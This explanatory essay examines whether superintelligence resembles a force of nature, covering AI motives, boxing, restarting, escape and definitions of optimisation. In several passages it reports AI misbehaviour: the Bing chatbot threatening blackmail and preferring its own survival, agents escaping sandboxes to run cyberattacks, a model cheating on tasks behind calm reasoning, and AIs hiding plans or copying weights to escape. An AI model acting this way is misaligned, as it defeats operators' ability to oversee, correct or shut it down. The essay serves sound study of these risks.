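# Superintelligence as a Force of Nature: Motives, Escape and Containment

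## The claim, its terms and its history

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to reason from a comparison. The most familiar comparison is with a person. People who use this human model predict what the machine would do by asking what a person in its place would feel and do. Some writers on AI risk think this is misleading and prefer the force-of-nature model, which compares a superintelligence to a flood or a fire, something powerful and indifferent that nobody can persuade, shame or deter. They usually add that people could not contain a superintelligence by cutting it off from the world or by restarting it.

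### The argument in four steps

The argument lies scattered over many texts, few of which state all of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence would not have human motives by default. It would feel anger, pride or a longing for freedom only if its makers put them there or its training happened to produce them.
2. Its effects would resemble those of a natural force: great power, no malice, no response to appeals.
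3. It would nonetheless press against whatever limits its operators set.
4. So isolating it or restarting it would fail to contain it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that instincts such as hitting back are products of evolution and would not appear in a machine's code by themselves. Somebody might still put them there, which is why the words "by default" matter. Skeptics of AI risk also appeal to the absence of human motives. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Michael Shermer holds that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human and computer nature, since humans have emotions and computers do not. The survey also gives a reply using a stock example, an AI whose programmers told it to make as many paperclips as possible. If that AI calculates that wiping out humanity would help production, whether to call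 its conduct aggression is a matter of definition. Shermer's point counts against stories of robot revenge but does not rule out the paperclip case.

Much of the comparison with nature relies on the paperclip example, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, describes the outcome as devastation "without malice, merely by efficient optimization". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) likewise attributes the risk to indifference, comparing it to the way people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, with no particular wish to enslave the species. The parallel is imperfect because campaigners can and sometimes do shame farmers, whereas the force-of-nature model rules out shaming a superintelligence.

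On the usual account, an indifferent system might still resist containment because containment gets in the way of almost any goal. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* applies this to the off switch, arguing that whatever unintended aim an AI has, making sure that nobody can turn it off probably helps. Staying switched on would then be an instrumental goal, one the system pursues only because it helps achieve another.

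Even so, the conclusion about containment also depends on the premise that the system would be able to get past the barriers. In a short dialogue from 2002 by Yudkowsky, one speaker accepts that sealed hardware might hold a "dumber-than-human AI" but says that a much smarter one would persuade its keepers to let it out. *From Slaves to Synths?* supposes that a superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into compliance. These claims about ability need their own evidence, because a weak system with the same goals would stay where its operators put it.

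A worse difficulty is that the picture of a flood fits poorly with the prediction of an escape. A flood has no goals. It does not probe a levee for the weakest point, wait until the watchman sleeps, or hide how high it has risen, and this is a large part of why engineers can hold rivers back. If a superintelligence were like that, containing it would only require thick enough walls, and there would be no special reason to expect failure. But people worry about a different kind of escape. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, describes a smart AI with a strong incentive to bide its time and conceal its plans until it can get onto the internet. This is how a prisoner behaves, so the argument appears to end up relying on the human model it rejected at the start.

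HackerNoon's *AIs will be dangerous because unbounded optimizing power leads to existential risk* tries to resolve the problem by saying that such a machine "won't have motives; it will only have goals". That may well be the right distinction, but the argument also needs an explanation of how something without fear or resentment could still search for a way out, and how far the comparison with a flood would still hold if it did.

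### Superintelligence, containment, box, restart, escape

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has long argued that superintelligence would be dangerous. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Bostrom's definition is slightly looser and requires superiority in virtually all domains. Older texts use the term "transhuman AI". AlphaGo Zero does not qualify because it could only play the board game Go, although in three days it went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player. A system that outdid everyone at science but was very bad at conversation would be a borderline case. Such cases matter here because Yudkowsky's argument against isolation depends on the AI's skill at persuasion.

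Containment is any measure that limits what an AI can affect, such as pulling out its network cable. It is distinct from changing what the AI aims at, for example by teaching it to value honesty. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile of the Skype co-founder and AI-safety donor Jaan Tallinn, describes some researchers who design enclosures and off switches and others who hope that machines can learn human values.

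A box contains an AI by isolating it, so that it can reach the world only through a narrow, watched channel. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI runs on sealed hardware with a single line to the programmers, and the person who decides whether to let it out is called the gatekeeper. An assistant that browses the web and sends email is not in a box, however carefully its makers trained it.

Restarting a system means stopping it and running it again from a saved earlier state, as a player reloads a saved game. Shutting it down means stopping it for good. A restart can undo changes made inside the system since the save, but not changes outside it. For example, an email sent before the restart stays in the recipient's inbox.

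Escape, the hardest of these terms to define, means an AI's gaining lasting influence or continued operation beyond what its operators allow. The definition does not include motive, so deciding whether an AI has escaped does not require knowing what it wanted. The clearest cases involve copies. *Can we just pull the plug?* lists code running elsewhere on the internet, refuge in a rogue state's data centre, and smaller versions on stolen computers. But an AI could also escape in this sense while staying on its own machine, if its answers steered the people who read them. Popular Science reports that worry even about an "oracle", a walled-off AI that only answers questions. A program that breaks out of its test environment but halts a minute later, with no lasting effect, has not escaped.

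If an AI persuades a fully authorized gatekeeper to open the box, the gatekeeper has formally allowed it to leave. Writers on the subject still count this as an escape, and reasonably so, because the limit that the operators set beforehand has failed.

### How developers build current AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined programmers deliberately designing an AI's goal system and then teaching the AI. Developers now work differently, which affects the whole argument.

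A large language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p* (natural log), which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Programmers don't write rules for anger or bargaining, but a model is better at predicting what angry or bargaining people write next if its weights capture something about both.

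Further training turns this predictor into a usable assistant. Developers commonly show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score might be the number of automatic tests the code passes. This process strengthens any habit that raises the score, which may include habits that nobody intended.

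Training produces a set of files containing the weights. Staff can copy and store these files, and run many copies at once on suitable hardware. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, while the system keeps the details of the current job in a temporary working text and in any notes it saves. An agent is a model with tools. Software passes the model's output to a web browser, a command line or an email account, returns the result, and lets the model choose the next action, repeating this until the job is done. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that handles software engineering work that skilled engineers typically do.

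The way models are trained and copied complicates the argument. Models learn from text full of human motives, which is a reason to doubt that a model would lack anything resembling them. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour that no programmer wrote down. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an AI could in principle escape while the original was still running under its operators' watch, and restarting the original would not stop the copy.

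### From 2001 to the present

Yudkowsky had made much of the argument by June 2001. He denied that AIs would have human instincts, and he advised designers to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI and not to count on someone shutting down the first version. His 2002 page described the AI-box experiment, in which he played the AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation may be a basic drive of AI systems. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom proposed the question-answering oracle as a safer design, and in 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discussed the paperclip example at length.

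Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment (getting its goals to match human values) would be irreversible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification (2026), an interview programme, that control would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however the AI changes and whoever hacks it.

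The phrase "force of nature" has no known founding text. The literature contains a family of comparisons, which do not all make the same point. The closest to the force-of-nature model is *AI as a natural disaster*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. It recommends leaving motive out when talking to newcomers, because people who start wondering why an AI would hate them think of Skynet, the hostile computer of the *Terminator* films, and conclude that an AI wouldn't hate them. The post uses the example of a book that explains flawlessly how to kill everyone. It argues that nobody should leave such a book lying about, and that a machine that could write it calls for the same caution. The analogy isolates capability, but a book harms no one until a reader follows it, so the danger still depends on the reader's agency. The post acknowledges this and replies that, with the right knowledge,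 very little agency would be enough.

Other uses of natural imagery are further from the claim. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has a section headed "Playing with fire" and calls human abilities "a force of unprecedented potency", but its subject throughout is agents more intelligent than people. Wait But Why (2015) observes that a chimpanzee takes a skyscraper for part of nature because it cannot conceive that anyone built it, which is a point about incomprehension rather than indifference. In 2001 Yudkowsky likened a *friendly* superintelligence to a law of physics that would make it impossible to harm people without their consent. *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd, uses no natural imagery and suggests its title as a substitute for "superintelligence", to avoid the older word's human connotations.

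By late 2026, AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. In November METR, an independent evaluator, found that models inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Escape had by then become a public issue. OpenAI agents had broken out of their sandboxes (closed test environments) during training and carried out cyberattacks. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) reports a poll from that month in which 64% of some 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though he notes that critics have accused the pollster of asking leading questions. Franzen expects any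 AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it, which assumes that a mind's values depend on its intelligence.

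## Why a superintelligence need not have human motives

People predict one another largely by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that this method gives wrong predictions about machines. Humans were the only intelligent beings our ancestors had to deal with, so we don't instinctively notice that our intuitions about other minds apply only to humans. In Chapter 4 of *Creating Friendly AI*, he tries to separate the traits any capable mind would need from those humans have only because of how they evolved.

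Yudkowsky argued that resentment, status-seeking and a flattering view of oneself are complex adaptations, which are traits with many working parts that evolution fitted together over a long time, as it did with the eye. He also argued that such traits arise only under particular selection pressures, meaning conditions in which individuals with the trait leave more descendants. Developers do not build AI under those pressures, so he concluded that an AI will not rebel as a slave or a rival would.

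### Retaliation, vanity and rebellion

The chapter's main example is a punch in the nose. When somebody punches a person, adrenaline rises and the hands form fists before the person has thought about it, because evolution made hitting back a reflex. A young AI has no such reflex and might conclude only that it should not stand in the same place next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask whether the punch served some purpose, and whether it should punch itself from time to time. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to cause damage, and that the target was the AI as a whole rather than, say, its memory chips. It would also have to understand that two parties can oppose each other, as chess players do, and that people hesitate to hit someone who may hit back.

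An AI might still decide to hit back, but only as an instrumental goal, which it would drop whenever retaliation stopped being useful. Yudkowsky says people repeatedly objected that instincts are faster, so an efficient AI would give itself an instinct to retaliate. He answers that brain cells work at about 200 steps a second, which leaves no time to reason from first principles in a fight, while a processor running at two billion steps a second can rederive the case for retaliation in almost no time. A built-in reflex would speed up the AI's response by perhaps 1% at best, and it would also fire when hitting back damaged the AI's other goals.

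To explain why people hold beliefs that favour themselves, Yudkowsky imagines four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks and gets no support. The second wants to serve the tribe but expects, correctly, to do only as well as anyone else, which gives people little reason to choose him. The third wants the perks and lies about being the best candidate, but the neighbours are good at spotting lies. The fourth wins because he sincerely wants to serve and sincerely, though wrongly, believes that he would do far better than the rest. Selection therefore favours people who honestly overrate themselves. An AI would need a similar history to acquire this bias, with competition and cooperation, a politics in which lying helped people get ahead, and something like a face that reveals what the speaker believes. Without that history, Yudkowsky says,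 an AI is about as likely to bend its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in favour of itself.

Yudkowsky describes selfishness, a goal system centred on oneself, as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". On this view, an unselfish AI would have no underlying selfishness to restrain, so its makers would not have to worry about that restraint failing. The same reasoning applies to rebellion. Humans evolved to notice exploitation, resent low rank and overthrow the chief when they could, because tribal politics helped decide which of our ancestors got food and mates. An AI without that past might do things that people would call hostile, but it would not do them out of long-hidden resentment.

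Lacking human motives does not make an AI safe. In one of the chapter's footnotes, an AI that controls a city's traffic starts running over pedestrians to increase speeds, because it has never occurred to the AI that this is bad. An AI may also lack motives that people would like it to have. Any AI that is roughly our equal has reason to stay on good terms with us, even if its final goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake, because we can help it or hurt it. But humans also have an instinct for friendship that lasts after it stops being useful, and Yudkowsky expects an AI to lack that instinct unless somebody builds it in.

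The story of the four candidates is a thought experiment, so it shows only how selection could produce self-deception. The most doubtful premise is that such traits arise only under those pressures. In 2001, people suggested that artificial evolution, in which programmers breed AIs and keep the best, could also produce them. Yudkowsky replied that breeding would have to reproduce the exotic conditions of human prehistory to yield human instincts. He thought breeding AIs on test problems would more likely produce one whose final goal was to solve the problem in front of it. That is a fair guess about reinforcement learning too, but it doesn't cover AIs that learn from human writing.

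### The adversarial attitude

If an AI has no inborn urge to rebel, it makes little sense to prepare for it as one would for a treacherous person. Yudkowsky calls this habit the adversarial attitude. He finds it in old stories about wishes, where a resentful djinn obeys the letter of a command but twists its meaning, and in technical debates where people keep adding clauses to an instruction so that an AI can't misread it. People with this attitude add many safeguards against things that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he writes, where "Friendly" means reliably good for humans.

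Yudkowsky's alternative is to build an AI that arrives at the right wishes by itself, rather than hand it a list of orders. He wanted programmers to reproduce in the AI whatever produces good wishes in people. A person who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about misreading the decision as an order to pave the street over, because whoever forms the wish also understands it.

He objected to a design whose safety depended on overpowering an unwilling mind, not to safeguards in general. A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and a programming error can corrupt a goal. A well-built AI would see those dangers as clearly as its makers and help guard against them. The remark that the makers have "already lost" once the AI's goals go wrong fits a superintelligence much better than a chatbot, because operators can still switch off and repair a weak system.

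### An alien, an unpaid worker and a chess computer

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. One of their examples is the old pulp-magazine cover showing a bug-eyed alien carrying off a beautiful woman. The illustrators imagined looking at the woman as the alien and found her attractive. They presumably had no theory of how a giant insect could have evolved to desire human women. Nobody drew an alien carrying off a pine tree, although a creature with a different ancestry would have no more reason to want a woman than a tree.

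People can make the same mistake when arguing about AI risk. Some expect future AIs to be offended at having worked hard for no pay, and to take revenge on humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this even though it supports their conclusion that superintelligence is dangerous. A sense of fairness and a taste for revenge depend on particular machinery in the human brain, and a machine can be very intelligent without it. They object to assuming without argument that AIs will have such feelings, but they leave open the possibility that someone could supply an argument.

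Their evidence that a machine can do without human motives comes from chess. In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, called the idea of a computer beating him ridiculous, because he thought winning took intuition and imagination. In February 1996, in the first game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He lost that game, won the match, and lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue had found the move by searching enormous numbers of continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a fairly simple rule. It took no pleasure in chess and had no wish to prove itself. A rising human player who lost both motives would play much worse, but Deep Blue's way of choosing moves didn't depend on them.

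Deep Blue shows that skilled, persistent pursuit of a result does not require ambition. It is weaker evidence of what other machines will be like inside. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* can confidently state that Deep Blue had no passion for chess because engineers wrote its code and understood it in detail, but nobody understands a large language model that well.

### Mechanomorphism

An AI that is good at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant. The worry in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* is that a superintelligence "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". People who give up the error of picturing an AI as a person may make a second error and picture it as a mere machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism. Their example is the idea that an AI will carry on blindly with its task, like a runaway lawn mower, and wipe out humanity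 without ever learning that people wanted something else.

This is a change of emphasis from 2001, when Yudkowsky distinguished the resentful djinn from the golem of folklore, which ruins a task because it does not understand what its master wanted. He treated the golem's failure as a real way for an AI to go wrong. A superintelligence would understand what its operators wanted, so it would not fail in this way. The difference matters to operators because a machine that understands them but has other aims might hide its failures, which a machine that merely misunderstands them will not do.

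Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism both assume that any working mind must work like a human one. People who anthropomorphize a machine conclude that it must be like us because it works, while people who make the mechanomorphic error conclude that it can't really work because it is not like us. Kasparov made the second mistake in 1989, when he expected a computer to play like a human without the inspired moves. *The Matrix* combines the two errors: its machines have cold, unfeeling minds, yet they feel disgust at human emotion.

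The comparison with a flood, taken literally, invites mechanomorphism too.

### Motives learned from human writing

Before language models, writers who took superintelligence seriously mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that it need not have human motives. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) found that nearly all of them dismissed the robot uprising as anthropomorphic. But they were imagining machines that would start more or less from nothing. Current models start from human writing, and developers then train them to play a character, so they might pick up resentment by imitation.

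In another footnote, Yudkowsky allows that "a fairly stupid AI" might find the idea of punching back in human literature. He gives this possibility little weight, since an AI that copied without understanding might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. Something close to this happened in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail, declared its love for another, and told a third that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

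Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain such outbursts as role play. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a character, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. The conversation can then change that character. The training text is full of love triangles and of computers that attack humans to save themselves, so a user can steer the model into playing a rejected lover or a rogue AI, sometimes without meaning to.

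Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot's character is unsettled, with many possible characters remaining open and each new line of dialogue ruling some of them out. They do not think that a single actor with private aims sits behind these characters. In their words, it is "role-play all the way down". The object in a game of twenty questions is unsettled in the same way. If a user asks the chatbot to reveal the object it was "thinking of", it names one that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because no object was ever fixed.

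This reassures them only a little, because a model that plays a character fighting for survival, and can also send email or move money, could do as much harm as a person really fighting for survival. Their account mainly covers models before fine-tuning (the further training that turns them into assistants), and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects it. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, suggests that as developers give these systems more abilities, it becomes more legitimate to speak of their beliefs and, to a degree, their goals.

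*The persona selection model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, extends the idea to finished assistants. According to this account, a model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining, drawn from real people, fictional people and fictional machines, and later training narrows down which of them the assistant is. Each training answer counts as evidence for the characters likely to give it. If the model is trained on answer *y* to question *x*, the new weight on character *c* is proportional to the old weight times P(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability that *c* would answer that way.

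Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with 1% of its weight on a Victorian naturalist and 99% on a modern helper, and that the naturalist is fifty times as likely as the helper to use an obsolete name for a bird. One example with an obsolete name raises the naturalist's share to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. In a similar real experiment that the post cites, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38, though nobody had trained it to give that answer.

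*The persona selection model* makes the idea of an AI resenting unpaid work seem less absurd. It warns that if the assistant character believes humans forced it to do menial labour without its consent, the model may portray it as resentful, and the assistant may then sabotage its developer in revenge. The post recommends treating the character as though it had moral status, whether or not it does. Yudkowsky and Soares asked for an argument before anyone attributed human emotions to an AI. This is such an argument, and it doesn't require the AI to have evolved or to feel anything.

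There is also evidence that human writing shapes models' internal activity as well as their choice of words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a characteristic pattern for each one.

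Sofroniew and colleagues then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned the choices into ratings like those of chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model was processing an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These patterns therefore affect what the model chooses, but the researchers caution that they may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything.

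### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* with the example of an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She may become very good at this, but it won't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. People sometimes predict anger by letting themselves feel a little of it, which works because human brains share the same basic structure. A language model starts with nothing in common with the people it has to predict, so it has no reason to use this method. In their view, the model's human-sounding output masks whatever drives it, which is unknown and probably not very human.

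The reply is right that a system can predict an emotion without having it. It is less convincing about a finished assistant, because the developer has trained the assistant to play one character in almost every conversation, and to act as that character when it writes code or sends messages. An actress also has a life and wishes of her own outside her roles, and it is not clear that a language model has anything similar.

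*The persona selection model* describes a range of views on whether a language model has goals apart from those of the assistant character it plays. At one extreme, the model is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, that plays the assistant for alien purposes of its own. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character, and only the character has goals. Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the shoggoth view. When given text outside the usual chat format, Anthropic's finished models mostly just continue it, as a model fresh from pretraining would, and show no sign of pursuing goals of their own.

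But another test fits less well with the idea of a purely neutral engine. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, and stopped the message just before the result. When the model completed the message, the coin landed on the preferred task's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the version of the model from before the later training mostly gave the two sides about equal odds. The assistant's preferences had apparently influenced what the model wrote as the user. The post describes how several of the competing views could explain this, but does not claim to settle which is right.

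Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the emotion study, describes programming tasks with requirements that the model could not honestly meet. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, so someone reading the text would have missed what was driving it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the mask is an unreliable guide to what lies beneath it. But the model had learned this hidden influence from human writing, so a misleading mask doesn't prove that what lies beneath is alien.

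Most of the 2001 argument survives the objection from imitation. Resentment may well be a complex adaptation, and developers still don't build AI under the pressures of tribal life. But the objection weakens the premise that traits like resentment arise only under those pressures. People evolved resentment and wrote about it at length, and training on their writing can reproduce some of its effects without repeating that evolution. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion. A superintelligence need not have human motives, but nobody can rule out that one would have something that works like them.

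Training on human text does not mean that an AI will have human motives. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human text makes ideas such as kindness more prominent in an AI's thinking. But they say that this "doesn't help much", because an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, and an inexact copy of kindness could still end badly. An inexact copy of resentment could also do damage.

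Yudkowsky's answer about instincts assumed that an AI would decide for itself whether to turn a useful tactic into a fixed habit, and would decline because the gain in speed was so small. In current systems, the training algorithm makes that change, whatever the AI's goals are. A comment under *The persona selection model* quotes a passage from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, in which a model at first gathers resources because this helps it serve its users. Reasoning back to that purpose each time takes computation, so training gradually removes this step and the model ends up pursuing resources for their own sake. The scenario is speculative, but it shows how an instrumental goal could become a final one even if the AI would have had good reason to prevent it.

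How human the first superintelligence is might depend on how its makers divide its training between imitating people and reinforcement learning. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely by playing, with no human games to copy, try to win without drawing on any human character. Anthropic's researchers expect that much longer reinforcement learning would give language models more room to develop aims that belong to no persona. They had not noticed their persona-based account becoming less reliable during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew a great deal, and they think it could plausibly either stay useful or fail.

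## What it means to model a mind as a force of nature

If nobody can assume that a superintelligence would have human motives, forecasters need something other than empathy to go on. The force-of-nature model is one candidate, but it combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests limiting such comparisons to the form "This aspect of AI is like X". The comparison with a flood or a storm covers five aspects:

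1. Indifference: the system neither likes nor dislikes people.
2. Deafness: appeals and threats don't change what it does.
3. Scale: it is too powerful for people to stop with the means they have.
4. Pressure: it bears on every part of a barrier and gets through at the weakest point.
5. Lawlike behaviour: it follows regularities that people can learn and use to predict it.

A flood and a brain both obey the laws of physics, so judging these claims first requires some account of how the two differ.

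### Three ways to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett located the difference in how an observer can best predict a system. He described three strategies, or stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup, as an engineer does when calculating where a stone will land. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do. The owner of an alarm clock can predict that it will ring at seven without knowing how it works inside. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

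*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. An observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. For a network that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

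The human model is a version of the intentional stance in which the observer attributes a person's desires to the system. Taking the force-of-nature model literally means adopting the physical stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can take a position between the two, expecting it to defend its king without supposing that it is afraid of losing.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

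In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrates this odd kind of prediction by imagining a game between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a much worse player than either, so in any given position he would guess the same next move whichever of them was playing. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict the next move, but it does let him predict that Kasparov will probably win.

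Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house. He needs to know only that his friend wants to get him there, plans competently and knows the roads. Astronomers, by contrast, forecast the planets' positions by calculating forward from their current positions, so they need the intermediate steps to get the final positions.

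Yudkowsky calls whatever makes such predictions possible an "optimisation process". It steers the world into a small set of outcomes from many starting points, whether or not it has feelings, which places the concept between a flood and a person. He considers natural selection a similar case because biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism but can expect it to suit its surroundings.

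A pinball is only an apparent counterexample. People can predict that it will reach the bottom without predicting its bounces, but they don't need to assume that it is trying to get there. A reader's comment under *Belief in Intelligence* points out that anyone who knows the chance of a left or right bounce at each pin can prove that the ball will reach the bottom. In practice, predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win. A table giving the probability of each of his moves in every possible position would also be enough in principle, but nobody could write one.

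### Measuring optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on steering in two other posts from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. The observer lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the preferences of the process, and counts those that rank at least as high as the actual one. If *n* of the *N* possible outcomes do, the optimisation power in bits is

−log₂(*n* / *N*).

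Suppose a safe has ten switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 1,024 settings opens it. Somebody who opens the safe has hit the best 1 in 1,024 settings, which is 10 bits, because ten 2s multiplied together make 1,024. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits is about one in a million.

The number doesn't measure effort. A burglar who tries all 1,024 settings and one who works out the right setting from scratches on the switches both score 10 bits. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, meaning optimisation power relative to the resources used. By that standard he calls evolution stupid because it used vast amounts of time and material, even though it could make a butterfly and engineers in 2008 could not.

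A worse problem is that a river also scores well. Suppose someone ranks every spot in a valley by height, with the lowest ranked best, and the rain that fell on the hills ends up in the lowest 1/1,024 of the land. That result scores 10 bits, as many as the burglar's. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a comment under *Optimization* that without some limit on the possible preferences "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". *Defining optimization* likewise notes that whatever path a system takes, an observer can declare its exact end point to have been the target.

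Yudkowsky argues that an observer should credit a system with a goal only if doing so improves prediction. He pictures one person sending another a description of everything a system does. If stating the system's goal and its power at the start makes the whole message shorter, the goal is worth mentioning. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is as short as "it always wants to land heads". The river also fails, because "water runs downhill", together with a map, predicts both its bends and where it ends.

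This answer makes the verdict depend on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance towards humans, since it could predict their brains as people predict machinery. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures and adds a default distribution, the range of outcomes to expect if the agent does nothing. This default works for the burglar, because switches stay where they are if nobody touches them, but it is less clear what it would mean for a river to do nothing.

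A low score can also mislead. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that if any optimiser in a given place would score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimiser is there. This reasoning is sound for evolution or a river, but it would fail for an AI that was deliberately holding back.

### Recovering from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so after a disturbance. Flint considers the system as a whole and does not assume that one part of it is a mind steering the rest.

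One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If a programmer changes the estimate from 1.2 to 3, say, while the program is running, it will still reach 1.414, though a negative estimate would lead it to −1.414 instead. In most software, overwriting a variable halfway through would produce a wrong answer or a crash.

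A ball in a valley is also an optimising system on this definition, because it reaches the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way. A satellite is not, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the ball alone stops at the wall, but a sufficiently intelligent robot lifts it over. Both systems tend towards the same result, but the one with the robot can overcome more kinds of interference. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees.

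A flood therefore counts, but only weakly. Diverted water still ends up on low ground, but it can't get over a wall higher than its surface. *Defining optimization* describes very simple cases of this kind as "boring", since most people are interested in optimisation that is surprising in some way.

Daniel Filan proposed a bottle cap as a test of definitions of an optimiser. The cap keeps water in a bottle, and the molecules have far fewer ways to be inside the bottle than to be anywhere, so some definitions absurdly count the cap as an optimiser. Flint's definition excludes it because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so nothing moves from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one. The cap also does nothing to bring back a drop that someone takes out. Filan also asks about the liver of a person who is working to make money. The person would have no income without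 the liver, but it would be odd to say that the liver is pursuing income. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of which organ does the optimising has no answer in general.

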